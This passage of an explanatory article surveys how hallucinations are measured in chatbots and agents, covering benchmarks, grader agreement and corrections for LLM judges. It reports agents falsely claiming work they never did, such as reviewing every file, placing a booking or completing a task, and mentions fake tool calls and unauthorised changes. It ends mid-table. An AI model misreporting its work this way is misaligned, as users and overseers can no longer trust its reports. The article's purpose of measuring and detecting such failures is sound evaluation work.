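In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rises as the conversation goes on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first reply the models repeated in later replies. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of 166 (20 percent), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4 percent).

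Ten repeated references can't account for much of an increase across hundreds of replies. An early error can also do damage without the same reference appearing again, as the wrong storm date did. Another, simpler explanation is that the simulated user has to ask specific follow-up questions, and a question about one detail of one precedent is probably harder than a broad opening question.

The coding results make this explanation more plausible, since the rate in those conversations falls from turn to turn. They typically begin with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or explaining why a query is slow. Fan and colleagues point out that a narrower task leaves less room for inventive but wrong code. A shorter reply also has fewer places for an error, and a single error is enough to get it flagged. In both cases, the direction of the trend may depend largely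 on what the user asks next.

A tester could separate the two explanations by rewording the third question from each conversation so that it makes sense alone, then asking it in a new conversation. If the error rate stays the same, the questions were hard. If it falls, something in the history caused the extra errors, and the tester could then correct the false statements in the history and ask again.

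*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) tests long answers to questions that demand specialist knowledge. Most models did worse on most measures in a conversation than when they received a single question. The researchers then pasted the earlier turns and the final question into one long prompt, which gave the models the same information in a different format. The models scored higher on factual performance than in either of the other settings and were more concise, but they also hallucinated more. *KnowMT-Bench* suggests that the conversational format makes models more cautious and more wordy.

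If that is right, the format of the history can change the result even when its words stay the same. A tester who pastes recorded conversations into single prompts for convenience may get more hallucinations than the chatbot's users would. Wordiness also complicates the comparison, because padding an answer with safe statements lowers the density of errors without removing any.

### Obscure items and invented ones

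High hallucination rates in HalluHard could mean that models make things up freely or that specialist facts are hard to get exactly right. To investigate, Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions, each asked on its own. Some were about real but obscure artworks and research papers, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up. Both kinds used the same wording, for example "Who created the artwork titled...?" or "Which journal published the paper...?"

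Models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, and more likely to give a false answer when it was real but obscure, such as "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar. This is probably because the training data contains a little about the real item, which leads the model to guess. Bang and colleagues had earlier observed something similar with invented names.

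A low error rate on invented items is therefore weak evidence that a system will admit ignorance about real ones. The experiment doesn't fully explain the gap between the two. Models may do better on invented titles because those titles sound invented. Some questions also ask for a paper's DOI, a long identifier that a model could easily get wrong even if it knew the paper well, so errors on real papers are likely for a reason that has little to do with misjudging what the model knows.

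The coding results show roughly the same pattern. GPT-5's replies contained a fault in 29 percent of cases in Python, a very widely used language, compared with 62 percent in Elixir and 63 percent in Scala. But familiarity isn't the only factor. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in R (30 percent) than in Elixir (23 percent), although R is far more common.

### What a check of citations misses

Fan and colleagues define hallucination by whether the training data or the context supports a statement, but they measure whether a citation supports it. This is practical because a citation gives the checker a specific document to open, but it changes what the hallucination rate describes. If a model learned a correct legal rule in training and attaches the wrong case to it, the measure counts this as a hallucination, even though the training data supports the rule. A lawyer who intends to cite the case would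 agree with the measure, while someone who only wants to know the rule might not.

The checker misses claims without citations. If a system writes five sentences with accurate citations and five false ones without any, the checker extracts only the cited sentences and records no hallucinations. The instruction to cite everything reduces this risk, but some systems follow it less consistently than others. A tester could measure the problem by having people mark the sentences that make factual claims in a sample of replies and reporting how many lack a citation.

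Sampling five claims per reply has a similar weakness. Fan and colleagues introduced it partly to keep models from gaining by saying little, and it does stop long replies from dominating the total. But a model that sticks to five safe claims will still outscore one that makes thirty, some of them difficult, because the second model's sample will include some of the difficult ones. Showing the difference would require a measure of what the reply covers.

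The checker matches sources strictly. In one case it rejected a reference because the model gave the article's pages as 637 to 644 instead of 637 to 645, though a human annotator accepted it. Strict matching makes sense for catching invented citations, which often have plausible but wrong details, but a reader who followed this reference would find the right article. The checker was too lenient in another case, where it accepted a claim about a court's treatment of the phonetic spelling "Fish-Fri". The claim credited the court with a general rule about puns in trademarks that is not in the ruling.

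Under the instructions for law, the judge records "no hallucination" if it can't open a cited page because the site blocks access or times out. This avoids penalizing a system for a technical fault, but if such claims stay in the denominator, citing sites that block access would lower a system's hallucination rate. Counting these claims separately would be safer.

The checker has been validated on only part of the test. For research questions, it agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time, but this figure is based on claims from only 10 replies, which two people checked independently. In law, one person reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with 94 percent of those on references and 86 percent of those on content. Reviewing existing verdicts probably makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch. The published checks don't cover medicine or coding. In coding,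 the judge is GPT-5-mini with search, and without search the same model produced a flagged fault in 55 percent of its own replies. Running the code would give more direct evidence of a missing package or function.

Only the OpenAI and Anthropic models have results with search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini's search mode because the checker couldn't open the links it returned, and the interfaces for the open models they tested had no built-in search. Gemini 3 Pro's 61.9 percent is therefore a result without search, while Claude's 30.2 percent is a result with it, and the difference is mostly due to search. When neither uses search, the two are less than 2 points apart.

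## Testing agents that search, use tools and report on their work

Fan and colleagues let some of the models in HalluHard search the web, which made those models simple agents, but graded only what the models told the user. Most of an agent's work happens between the request and the final report, and an agent that can act may also report actions it never took.

Suppose a charity gives an agent access to its files and a hotel booking system, and writes, "Three hotels have sent quotes for our dinner on 12 June. Read all three, put a hold on the cheapest, and tell me what you did."

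| Step | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the files, finds quotes from the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar, and plans to read them all | Correct |
| 2 | It opens the Alder's quote, which is for £4,200 including tax, and notes the price | Correct |
| 3 | It opens the Birch's quote, which is for £3,900 plus 20 percent tax, and notes "£3,900 including tax" | First error, since the total is £4,680 |
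| 4 | It compares the two prices and concludes that the Birch is the cheapest hotel | False, partly because of step 3 |
| 5 | It asks the booking system to hold a room at the Birch, and the request times out | Tool failure, but no false statement yet |
| 6 | It reports: "I read all three quotes. The Birch is the cheapest at £3,900 including tax, and I've placed a hold for 12 June." | Several false or unsupported claims |

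The agent never opened the Cedar's quote, which was for £4,000 including tax and therefore the cheapest.

The misread price at step 3 causes the wrong price in the report and helps cause the wrong choice of hotel. It doesn't explain the claims that the agent read all three quotes and placed a hold. Finding the first error gives a developer a place to start, but it doesn't explain every error in the report.

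### Five kinds of false statement

An agent can get facts wrong in at least five ways, and a tester needs different evidence to check each of them.

| Kind of error | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| False premise in the plan | "The dinner is for 200 people", when nobody gave a number | The request and earlier tool outputs |
| Invented tool or argument | The agent enters a discount code that it made up | The tool's documentation and the request |
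| Misread tool output | "£3,900 including tax" | The output itself |
| False claim in the final report | "The Birch is the cheapest" | The evidence collected, or the world |
| Claim of an action that didn't happen | "I read all three quotes" | The record of tool calls |

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sort agent hallucinations into planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use, with 14 subtypes. Some subtypes are actions rather than false statements, such as calling an unnecessary tool or starting two tools that conflict. The human-interaction category covers wrong information that came from the user. Qiu and colleagues use only three types: planning, tool use and "perception", their term for misreading what a tool returned. Neither scheme has a separate category for agents claiming work they didn't do.

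### What the record can settle

As with the airline's search assistant, some wrong answers come from a faulty document or poor retrieval, not from the model. Agents also face tool failures, such as the timeout at step 5. The agent hallucinates only at step 6, when it reports the hold as a fact.

The trajectory shows whether the agent opened the Cedar's quote and what the booking system returned, but not whether the hold exists, because the system may have accepted the request just before the connection failed. Someone has to check the booking system to find out. If the hold is there, the agent's claim was true, but the agent had no evidence for it.

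Testers also cannot establish from the trajectory whether the agent meant to deceive. An agent that falsely claims to have read a file may be lying, may have lost track of what it had done, or may habitually write reports that sound finished. A written thought such as "I'll say I read it" would be strong evidence of a lie, but its absence proves little, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer.

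Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define overclaiming without reference to intent. An agent overclaims if its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. They distinguish this from hallucination, which they say testers judge against the input or world knowledge. The distinction may help developers find the cause of a false statement, but an agent that overclaims still presents something false as fact, so testers measuring how often users receive false statements should count overclaims too.

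All of this assumes that the record is complete and genuine. Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, whose records the software may store separately, so a tester who saves only the main record could wrongly conclude that no agent opened a file. An agent that can write to its own record may also falsify it, so the safest record comes from software that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

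### Real runs with the first error marked

Evaluators can obtain ground truth for agents by having people read real trajectories and mark where the agents went wrong. AgentHallu contains 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps each. The tasks include trivia, science, mathematics and the use of software tools, and most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Ten graduate annotators labelled 443 of the trajectories as hallucinated and 250 as not.

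Liu and colleagues count a trajectory as hallucinated if it ends in a plausible but wrong answer. This definition can include trajectories that go wrong because of an arithmetic error, and it excludes those that contain a false statement but still reach the right answer.

They define the responsible step as the earliest one that, if replaced with a correct version, would lead the agent to the right final answer when it continued from there. This works well for a single error that spreads, but less well for the hotel run. If the agent had read the Birch's price correctly, it would have picked the Alder at £4,200. If it had opened the Cedar's quote but still misread the Birch's price, it would have picked the Birch. Neither correction alone leads to the Cedar, so by the strict definition no step is responsible.

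People find the labelling hard too. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed on 99 percent of the verdicts but only 78 percent of the steps. They were checking suggestions from language models that had seen the correct answer, which probably raised their agreement.

Liu and colleagues then asked 13 models to judge whether each trajectory contained a hallucination and to find the step that caused it. GPT-5 judged 71 percent of the trajectories correctly, not far above the 64 percent it would have scored by calling every one hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding the step, with 41 percent accuracy, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing. It found 64 percent of the reasoning errors but only 15 percent of the tool-use errors. The researchers suggest that following the state of an environment through a series of tool calls is harder than spotting a false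 statement in text.

Long trajectories were also harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40 percent of those with up to five steps and 24 percent of those with eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time and asking for a verdict after each raised its overall success rate from 33 to 43 percent, but used more than three times as many tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

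The results also look worse than they would on ordinary trajectories because of how the researchers chose the set. They first had four models judge each trajectory, then discarded the trajectories on which all four agreed. At least one model was therefore wrong on every remaining trajectory, so the four models' average accuracy on these couldn't have exceeded 75 percent in that round. All four were among the 13 models tested later.

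Because of the same filter, 443 out of 693 can't be used as the agents' error rate. The researchers also removed trajectories that had only one or two steps or ended without an answer. The remaining set therefore doesn't show how often the agents were wrong before the filtering.

### Errors planted on purpose

Another way is to start with sound trajectories and insert errors, so the tester knows exactly where they are. Qiu and colleagues did this for HALUCHECK, which tests whether models can detect hallucinations in English and Chinese. Its agent section uses trajectories from public collections.

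A language model alters one turn in each trajectory, then rewrites the later turns to keep the interaction coherent. In one example, a database lists an author's ID as 5, and the altered agent reports it as 8. In a subtler example, an agent looking for an actor's films decides to check Australian productions first because the actor is Australian, a premise that nothing in the task supports. Three models score each altered trajectory for quality, and all three scores must pass a threshold.

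Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models, including newer ones than those in AgentHallu, on a balanced sample. In English, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most accurate, at about 72 percent each. In Chinese, Gemini reached 65 percent, but all except two of the models scored between 45 and 53 percent, roughly the same as guessing. False premises in plans were harder to detect than misread outputs or faulty tool calls.

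Faults in the answer key may cause part of the difficulty. People inspected samples of 100 altered trajectories and judged 92 percent of the planted errors valid in English and 84 percent in Chinese.

HALUCHECK and AgentHallu also calculate scores for finding the original error differently. HALUCHECK counts only the altered trajectories that the model has already flagged, whereas AgentHallu counts all hallucinated trajectories. If a model flags 80 of 100 altered trajectories and finds the right turn in 60 of them, it scores 75 percent by HALUCHECK's formula and 60 percent by AgentHallu's. HALUCHECK's much higher results, such as 76 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in English, are therefore not directly comparable with AgentHallu's.

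Planted errors are useful only if detecting them is similar to detecting real ones. To check this, Qiu and colleagues ran their 14 models on AgentHallu. The share of errors a model caught on one test correlated strongly with the share it caught on the other (0.87), but overall accuracy on the two tests barely correlated (0.17). This may be because a model that flags a lot will catch many errors on both tests, while its false alarms depend more on the material. The English test is therefore weak evidence of a detector's accuracy on natural runs.

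The rewriting is another limitation. A model wrote the consequences of the planted error, so the agent had no chance to notice the error and recover. The researchers also decided how many trajectories to alter, so the share with errors doesn't measure how often agents make them.

### Worlds whose true state is known

A third way is to build a test world, so that software can work out the right answer from the world's state. *HalluWorld* does this with small grids containing rooms and hazards, with chess positions, and with records of work done by typing commands in a Linux terminal.

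A tester using a grid might ask which squares will still be passable after a flood spreads. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4 percent of the questions about what it could see, but on 25 percent of those about cause and effect. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors when an accurate notice about the rules was present (42 percent) than when it was absent (28 percent). Because the researchers can change one feature and keep the rest the same, they can attribute this difference to the notice more confidently than they could in an ordinary run.

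The terminal questions are closer to real work. The researchers took 132 recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and compared the files before and after particular commands. A language model then wrote 529 questions from those comparisons. GPT-5.5 got 6 percent of all the questions wrong, but 23 percent of those that test whether a model recognises that it lacks the evidence to answer. An agent with this weakness might report that a program installed correctly when the output doesn't show whether it did.

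The model that wrote the questions also rated them, and the researchers kept only those it considered answerable and hard. The error rates therefore overstate errors on typical questions, and the answers depend partly on a model's reading of the files. The tested models also read another agent's history instead of doing the work themselves. In a separate experiment, models answered questions while moving through a grid world or while reading a record of the same path. Moving reduced some reasoning models' errors by up to 13 points but could increase errors on tasks that relied on memory.

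To measure an error rate for ordinary use, someone would have to check the claims in a random sample of real runs. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23 percent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. The study comes closer to measuring ordinary use, but the 23 percent is a share of the misaligned episodes, not of all sessions.

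### Comparing the report with the final state

When a task changes something, the tester can often check the result instead of annotating the steps. *WorkBench* (2024) gave agents 26 tools for working with five practice databases and compared the databases at the end of each task with the correct outcome. An agent could pass by any route, even if it made an error along the way and then corrected it. The widely used τ-bench works the same way. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, a reference sequence of tool calls produces the target state, and any run that ends in an equivalent state passes.

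For the hotel request, a tester would do the following.

1. Copy the booking database before the run.
2. Let the agent finish, then copy the database again.
3. List every difference between the copies.
4. Compare the differences with the request, which called for one hold at the Cedar and nothing else.
5. Compare them with each change the agent claims to have made.

Details such as random booking numbers can make two correct databases look different. *AgentSkiller* (2026) therefore compares the changes made during a run with the changes in a reference solution, matching records by content instead of by ID.

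The check also needs to cover what should have stayed the same. A check that looked only for the correct hold would pass an agent that placed it but also cancelled last year's booking. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), which gives agents access to files, email and calendars, requires them to make the right changes while preserving relevant existing data. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replays an agent's successful changes from the starting state and looks for any that were unauthorised.

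Some testers have no real database to inspect. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) has one language model infer the state from the tool calls and another judge the result. This makes it easier to test agents in many settings, but it gives weaker evidence because the inferred state may itself contain a hallucination.

A correct final state doesn't prove that every statement the agent made along the way was true. An agent might read the wrong hotel's quote and still place a hold on the right room by luck. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) addresses this by checking whether the agent found evidence about the right person or object and carried it correctly into later actions. A failed task also doesn't show where the run went wrong, as *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) points out.

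Steps 1 to 4 measure whether the agent did the job, and only step 5 measures whether it told the truth about its work. An agent that fails the job but reports the failure has made no false claim.

### Reports of success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) made this comparison for 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers. The benchmark had already compared each final state with the correct one. For the 1,730 failures, Advani used a program to search the agent's closing message for phrases such as "has been successfully cancelled" or "I'm unable to". The last column below shows the results recalculated as a share of all runs.

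| Field | Runs | Failures | Claimed success, share of failures | Claimed success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

Companies can use the last column to see how many customers leave with a false assurance, and developers can use the second-to-last column to see whether an agent admits its failures. In that column, GPT-5.2 had the lowest share of the eight model families, at 13 percent, and a Qwen reasoning model had the highest, at 79 percent.

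In telecom, the simulated customer can also check and change things, which may be why false claims were so rare there. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only field that worked this way and it differed from the others in other ways too.

The program's labels matched a person's on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200, but they are based on a phrase in the message and the failure of the whole task, without a check of the particular action the message describes. If an agent issued a refund correctly but then changed the wrong flight, the true statement "your refund has been processed" could count as a false success. Matching each claim to a specific change in the database would avoid this.

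Advani also examined 1,879 failed runs of AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps. The agent had recorded either success or failure in each run, and in 76 percent it had recorded success. Using these records avoids interpreting the agent's wording, but the models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, and the figure excludes agents that always recorded success and runs in which the agent recorded nothing.

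### Claims to have read everything

A database check can't catch an agent that falsely claims to have read something, because reading doesn't change the database. Smyth and colleagues test for such claims with OverclaimBench, in which agents review a set of files. The five tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. The files fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so a lack of space can't explain why an agent skipped some.

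The researchers count a file as touched if a tool showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. This is generous, because an agent that saw one line of a 500-line file gets credit for it. A language model then compares the agent's report with the list of touched files and decides whether the agent claimed a complete review, admitted a gap or didn't mention the gap.

Agents touched every file in only 32 percent of 1,140 runs across 12 models. These are the results for some of the models, with 100 runs each.

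| Agent's model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Smyth and colleagues report that 80 percent of the incomplete reviews were misleading, meaning that the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The agent made an explicit false claim in 53 percent of the incomplete reviews, or 36 percent of all runs. The distinction between false claims and omissions matters most for Grok, which made the fewest false claims of the four models but most often left users unaware of a gap. Someone who asked Grok to review every file and received a report that mentioned no gap would reasonably assume that it had looked at them all.

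The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77 percent, but their users knew to keep looking. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents generally increased the number of files they covered, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading.

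Capable agents made such claims in the test under plausible conditions, without pressure or broken tools, but this doesn't mean they do so in a third of ordinary jobs. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus on them, which may have biased the results against Claude. The prompts also asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review, which gave them an opportunity to make a false claim.

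### Citations in research reports

Research agents search the web, read sources and write long reports with references. *ReportBench* (2025) found that these reports contain claims that the cited source doesn't support and references to sources that don't exist, the same two kinds of failure that HalluHard counts. In one example, OpenAI's Deep Research credited work to a researcher who had published on the subject, but whose paper was not among the report's references. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a web address that didn't exist. These examples don't show how often either kind of error happens. HalluHard gives some indication for shorter answers, where about 30 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's cited claims failed even with search.

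A tester can also check whether the agent opened a cited source during the run. Suppose a report cites a real medical trial for the correct claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, but the agent saw only the trial's title in a list of search results. Checking the citation would find nothing wrong, but the trajectory would show that the agent had not read the trial. If the agent wrote "I reviewed the trial" in its report, that claim is false.

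An agent may open forty pages and write sixty claims, and a list of visited pages doesn't show which page supports which claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and make contradictions between sources visible. A tester could then check the linked passage instead of searching all forty pages, though the link might be wrong.

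### One percent per step

Long runs give small error rates more chances to do harm. The formula for the share of long answers that contain an error also applies to an agent's steps, if the errors are independent. With a 1 percent chance of an error at each step, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step, and the errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error over 100 steps. This explains why an agent that seems reliable in short tests can fail often in long jobs, but the calculation does not reliably predict how many final reports will be wrong.

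First, agents sometimes correct their own errors. If the booking system had returned a price of £4,680, the agent could have noticed its mistake about the tax and compared the hotels again. If agents corrected half their errors before the end, regardless of when they made them, the 18 percent would fall to about 10. Some errors also never affect the result, such as a wrong note about a hotel that was too expensive anyway.

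The steps also depend on each other. The misread price at step 3 led to a false comparison at step 4, so a tester who counts both is counting one mistake and its consequence. If every new error causes two more false steps, counting all three turns an error rate of 1 percent per step into 3 percent. The formula then gives a 46 percent chance of an error over 20 steps, although the chance of a first error is still 18 percent.

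Even the number of steps depends on how the run goes. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, Advani found that agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success made more calls, 51 compared with 34. An agent that gives up early and claims success has fewer steps where it could make an error, so the formula would make it look safer than one that keeps trying.

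## Checking the graders

When a tester reports 50 false claims in 1,000, the graders may have labeled some of those 50 incorrectly. The graders, whether people or language models, therefore need to be tested before anyone trusts the rate.

### Rules for human graders

Suppose a chatbot writes that Harrow Point Lighthouse is "about 30 metres tall", and the register gives 31. One grader accepts the rounding and another doesn't. Both have read the figures correctly, so they need a written rule rather than a reminder to take more care. The rule could be that a rounded figure passes if the answer says "about".

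Narrow questions prevent many such disputes. Baek, Noh and colleagues wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task in a joint test of AI agents by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). They preferred "No API keys were disclosed in any email" to the same sentence with "sensitive information", because a grader can look for a key without deciding what counts as sensitive. To find remaining ambiguities, Forum AI gave experts its draft criteria along with real chatbot responses, and revised the criteria where experts applying them in good faith reached different conclusions (*We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*).

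Graders shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, so the tester removes names and shuffles the answers. A grader who regularly uses a chatbot may still recognise its style. Graders also shouldn't see each other's labels or an LLM judge's verdict before they decide, because seeing a label makes them more likely to agree with it.

Two people then label the same answers independently, and a third settles any disagreements. The tester should keep the original labels, because graders can agree after a discussion even if the rules were unclear. If each answer takes half an hour to check, having two people label all 300 answers takes 300 hours. Having two people label a random 60 and one person label each of the rest takes 180 hours, and still lets the tester estimate how often graders disagree.

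The expertise a grader needs depends on the question. Any careful person can check whether a leaflet gives a particular year, but judging whether a dose is dangerous takes a pharmacist. Experts can also agree on a wrong grade, and including some claims whose correct grade is already certain will catch some of these errors.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who call nearly everything true will agree most of the time even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

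$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two graders label 100 claims. They agree that 88 are supported and 4 are unsupported. Of the remaining 8, each grader calls 4 unsupported that the other calls supported. They agree on 92 percent of the claims. But each grader used "supported" 92 times and "unsupported" 8 times, so chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08², or 85 percent, and kappa is only 0.46. This fits the labels, since when one grader calls a claim unsupported, the other agrees only half the time.

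Kappa also depends on how common unsupported claims are. If the graders had agreed on 46 supported and 46 unsupported claims and split the other 8 as before, they would still agree on 92 percent, but kappa would be 0.84. A tester should therefore publish the four counts as well as the kappa.

### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

An LLM judge can miss a false claim or flag a true one. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims it passes. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 claims are false, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The judge would flag 45 false claims and 95 true ones, giving a measured hallucination rate of 14 percent.

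| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All claims | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 14 percent of claims as errors, almost three times the true rate, and two-thirds of those flags are false alarms. It is right about 90 percent of claims, less than the 95 percent a useless judge would get by passing every claim.

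Testers often publish only agreement figures for their graders. For NewsBench, Forum AI refined a set of AI judges until they agreed with a consensus of its experts 86 percent of the time. The judges then graded 12,542 responses to 3,136 prompts and found at least one factual error in about 30 percent of the responses. The rate was 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok.

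The launch post gives a single agreement figure, 86 percent, for a benchmark that grades neutrality and sources as well as accuracy. If that figure applied to the accuracy labels, the judges would have mislabelled 14 percent of responses by the experts' standard. The true error rate would be 16 percent if all of those were false alarms and 44 percent if all were misses. If the 86 percent also held for each chatbot separately, ChatGPT's rate could be as high as 23 percent and Gemini's as low as 11, so their order isn't certain. Claude and Grok would still be above 25 percent, which is worse than ChatGPT. These are extreme cases, and mistakes in both directions probably partly cancel out, but estimating how much would require the judges' sensitivity and specificity.

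Refining a judge until it agrees with experts can also overfit it to the answers they labelled. If the tester measures final agreement on the same answers used for tuning, the judge will probably do worse on new answers than that figure suggests. The tester should set some labelled answers aside and use them only once, when the prompt is final.

### Correcting the reported rate

A tester who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rate. The judge's flags consist of the false claims it catches and the true claims it wrongly flags:

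$$\text{observed}=\text{true}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

$$\text{observed}=\text{true}\times(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)+(1-\text{specificity})$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.04/0.8, which recovers the 5 percent.

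Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The 2025 paper counts correct answers instead of errors, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in its version. The tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The sample can contain a larger share of errors than the test does, provided the judge spots them equally well in both.

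### When the correction fails

Small calibration sets make the corrected rate unstable. A random 200 claims from the example would include about 10 false and 190 true ones, and the judge should wrongly flag about 19 of the true ones. Through ordinary chance variation, it might flag 13 or 25. The tester would then estimate the specificity at 93 or 87 percent and calculate a corrected error rate of 8.6 or 1.1 percent.

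Lee and colleagues' formula for this uncertainty gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way for 1,000 judged claims and those 200 human labels. The human labels alone would be more precise, because 200 randomly chosen claims with a 5 percent error rate give a margin of about 3 points. When errors are rare and the judge raises many false alarms, correcting the judge's rate can give a less precise estimate than using only the human labels.

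The correction can also mislead when one system's answers are easier for the judge to grade than another's. Suppose systems A and B both have a true error rate of 5 percent, but the judge's specificity is 90 percent on A's answers and 94 percent on B's, perhaps because B writes more plainly. The judge marks 14 percent of A's answers and 10.2 percent of B's as errors. A tester who calibrated the judge on A alone and applied the result to both would estimate error rates of 5 percent for A and 0.25 percent for B, and wrongly conclude that B is more accurate.

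An AI judge can rank two models in the wrong order, and correcting its scores can make the error larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared calibration data put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a Gemma lead. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

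Labelling a separate sample for each system is safer. Fiedler favours prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels for one system and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust them, with smaller adjustments when the judge is weaker. In the biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about three times the true margin. With a judge that poor, it makes sense to weaken the claim or find a better judge.

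### What the judge needs to see

Giving a judge the source material can improve its accuracy more than choosing a more expensive judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges the same answers with and without the source. The most expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On claims with existing labels, the researchers averaged the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims passed, so guessing would score 50 percent. All three judges scored between 56 and 59 percent without the source and between 77 and 80 percent with it.

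One of their examples shows why a stronger model can't make up for a missing source. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't say. The judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three attempts without the passages, since it reads like a careful refusal to guess. When the judge was given the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price per square foot.

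With only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, the judge still found 98 percent of the errors it found with the whole source. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the precision gained from the source, perhaps because a good summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. Stating the requirements in the prompt greatly reduced false alarms, and making the judge cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced them by another 14 percent. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set beforehand, so their measurements deserve more weight than their theory.

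In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges missed faults when the record they relied on had gaps. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of these faults again, but their false alarms also returned. The comparison used only 24 pairs of documents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Six judges and 416 planted faults

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) ran a controlled study of how judges handle agents' mistakes. The agents looked up test results and placed orders in a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made copies with one fault each, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a reported value that contradicts the record. Six open models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

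The design exposes a judge that flags everything, because such a judge flags the originals too. The table shows the results when Ghafouri told the judges to examine each step. The last two columns show the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged, in percentage points.

| What the judge saw | Correct runs flagged | Extra flags, final answer unchanged by the fault | Extra flags, final answer changed |
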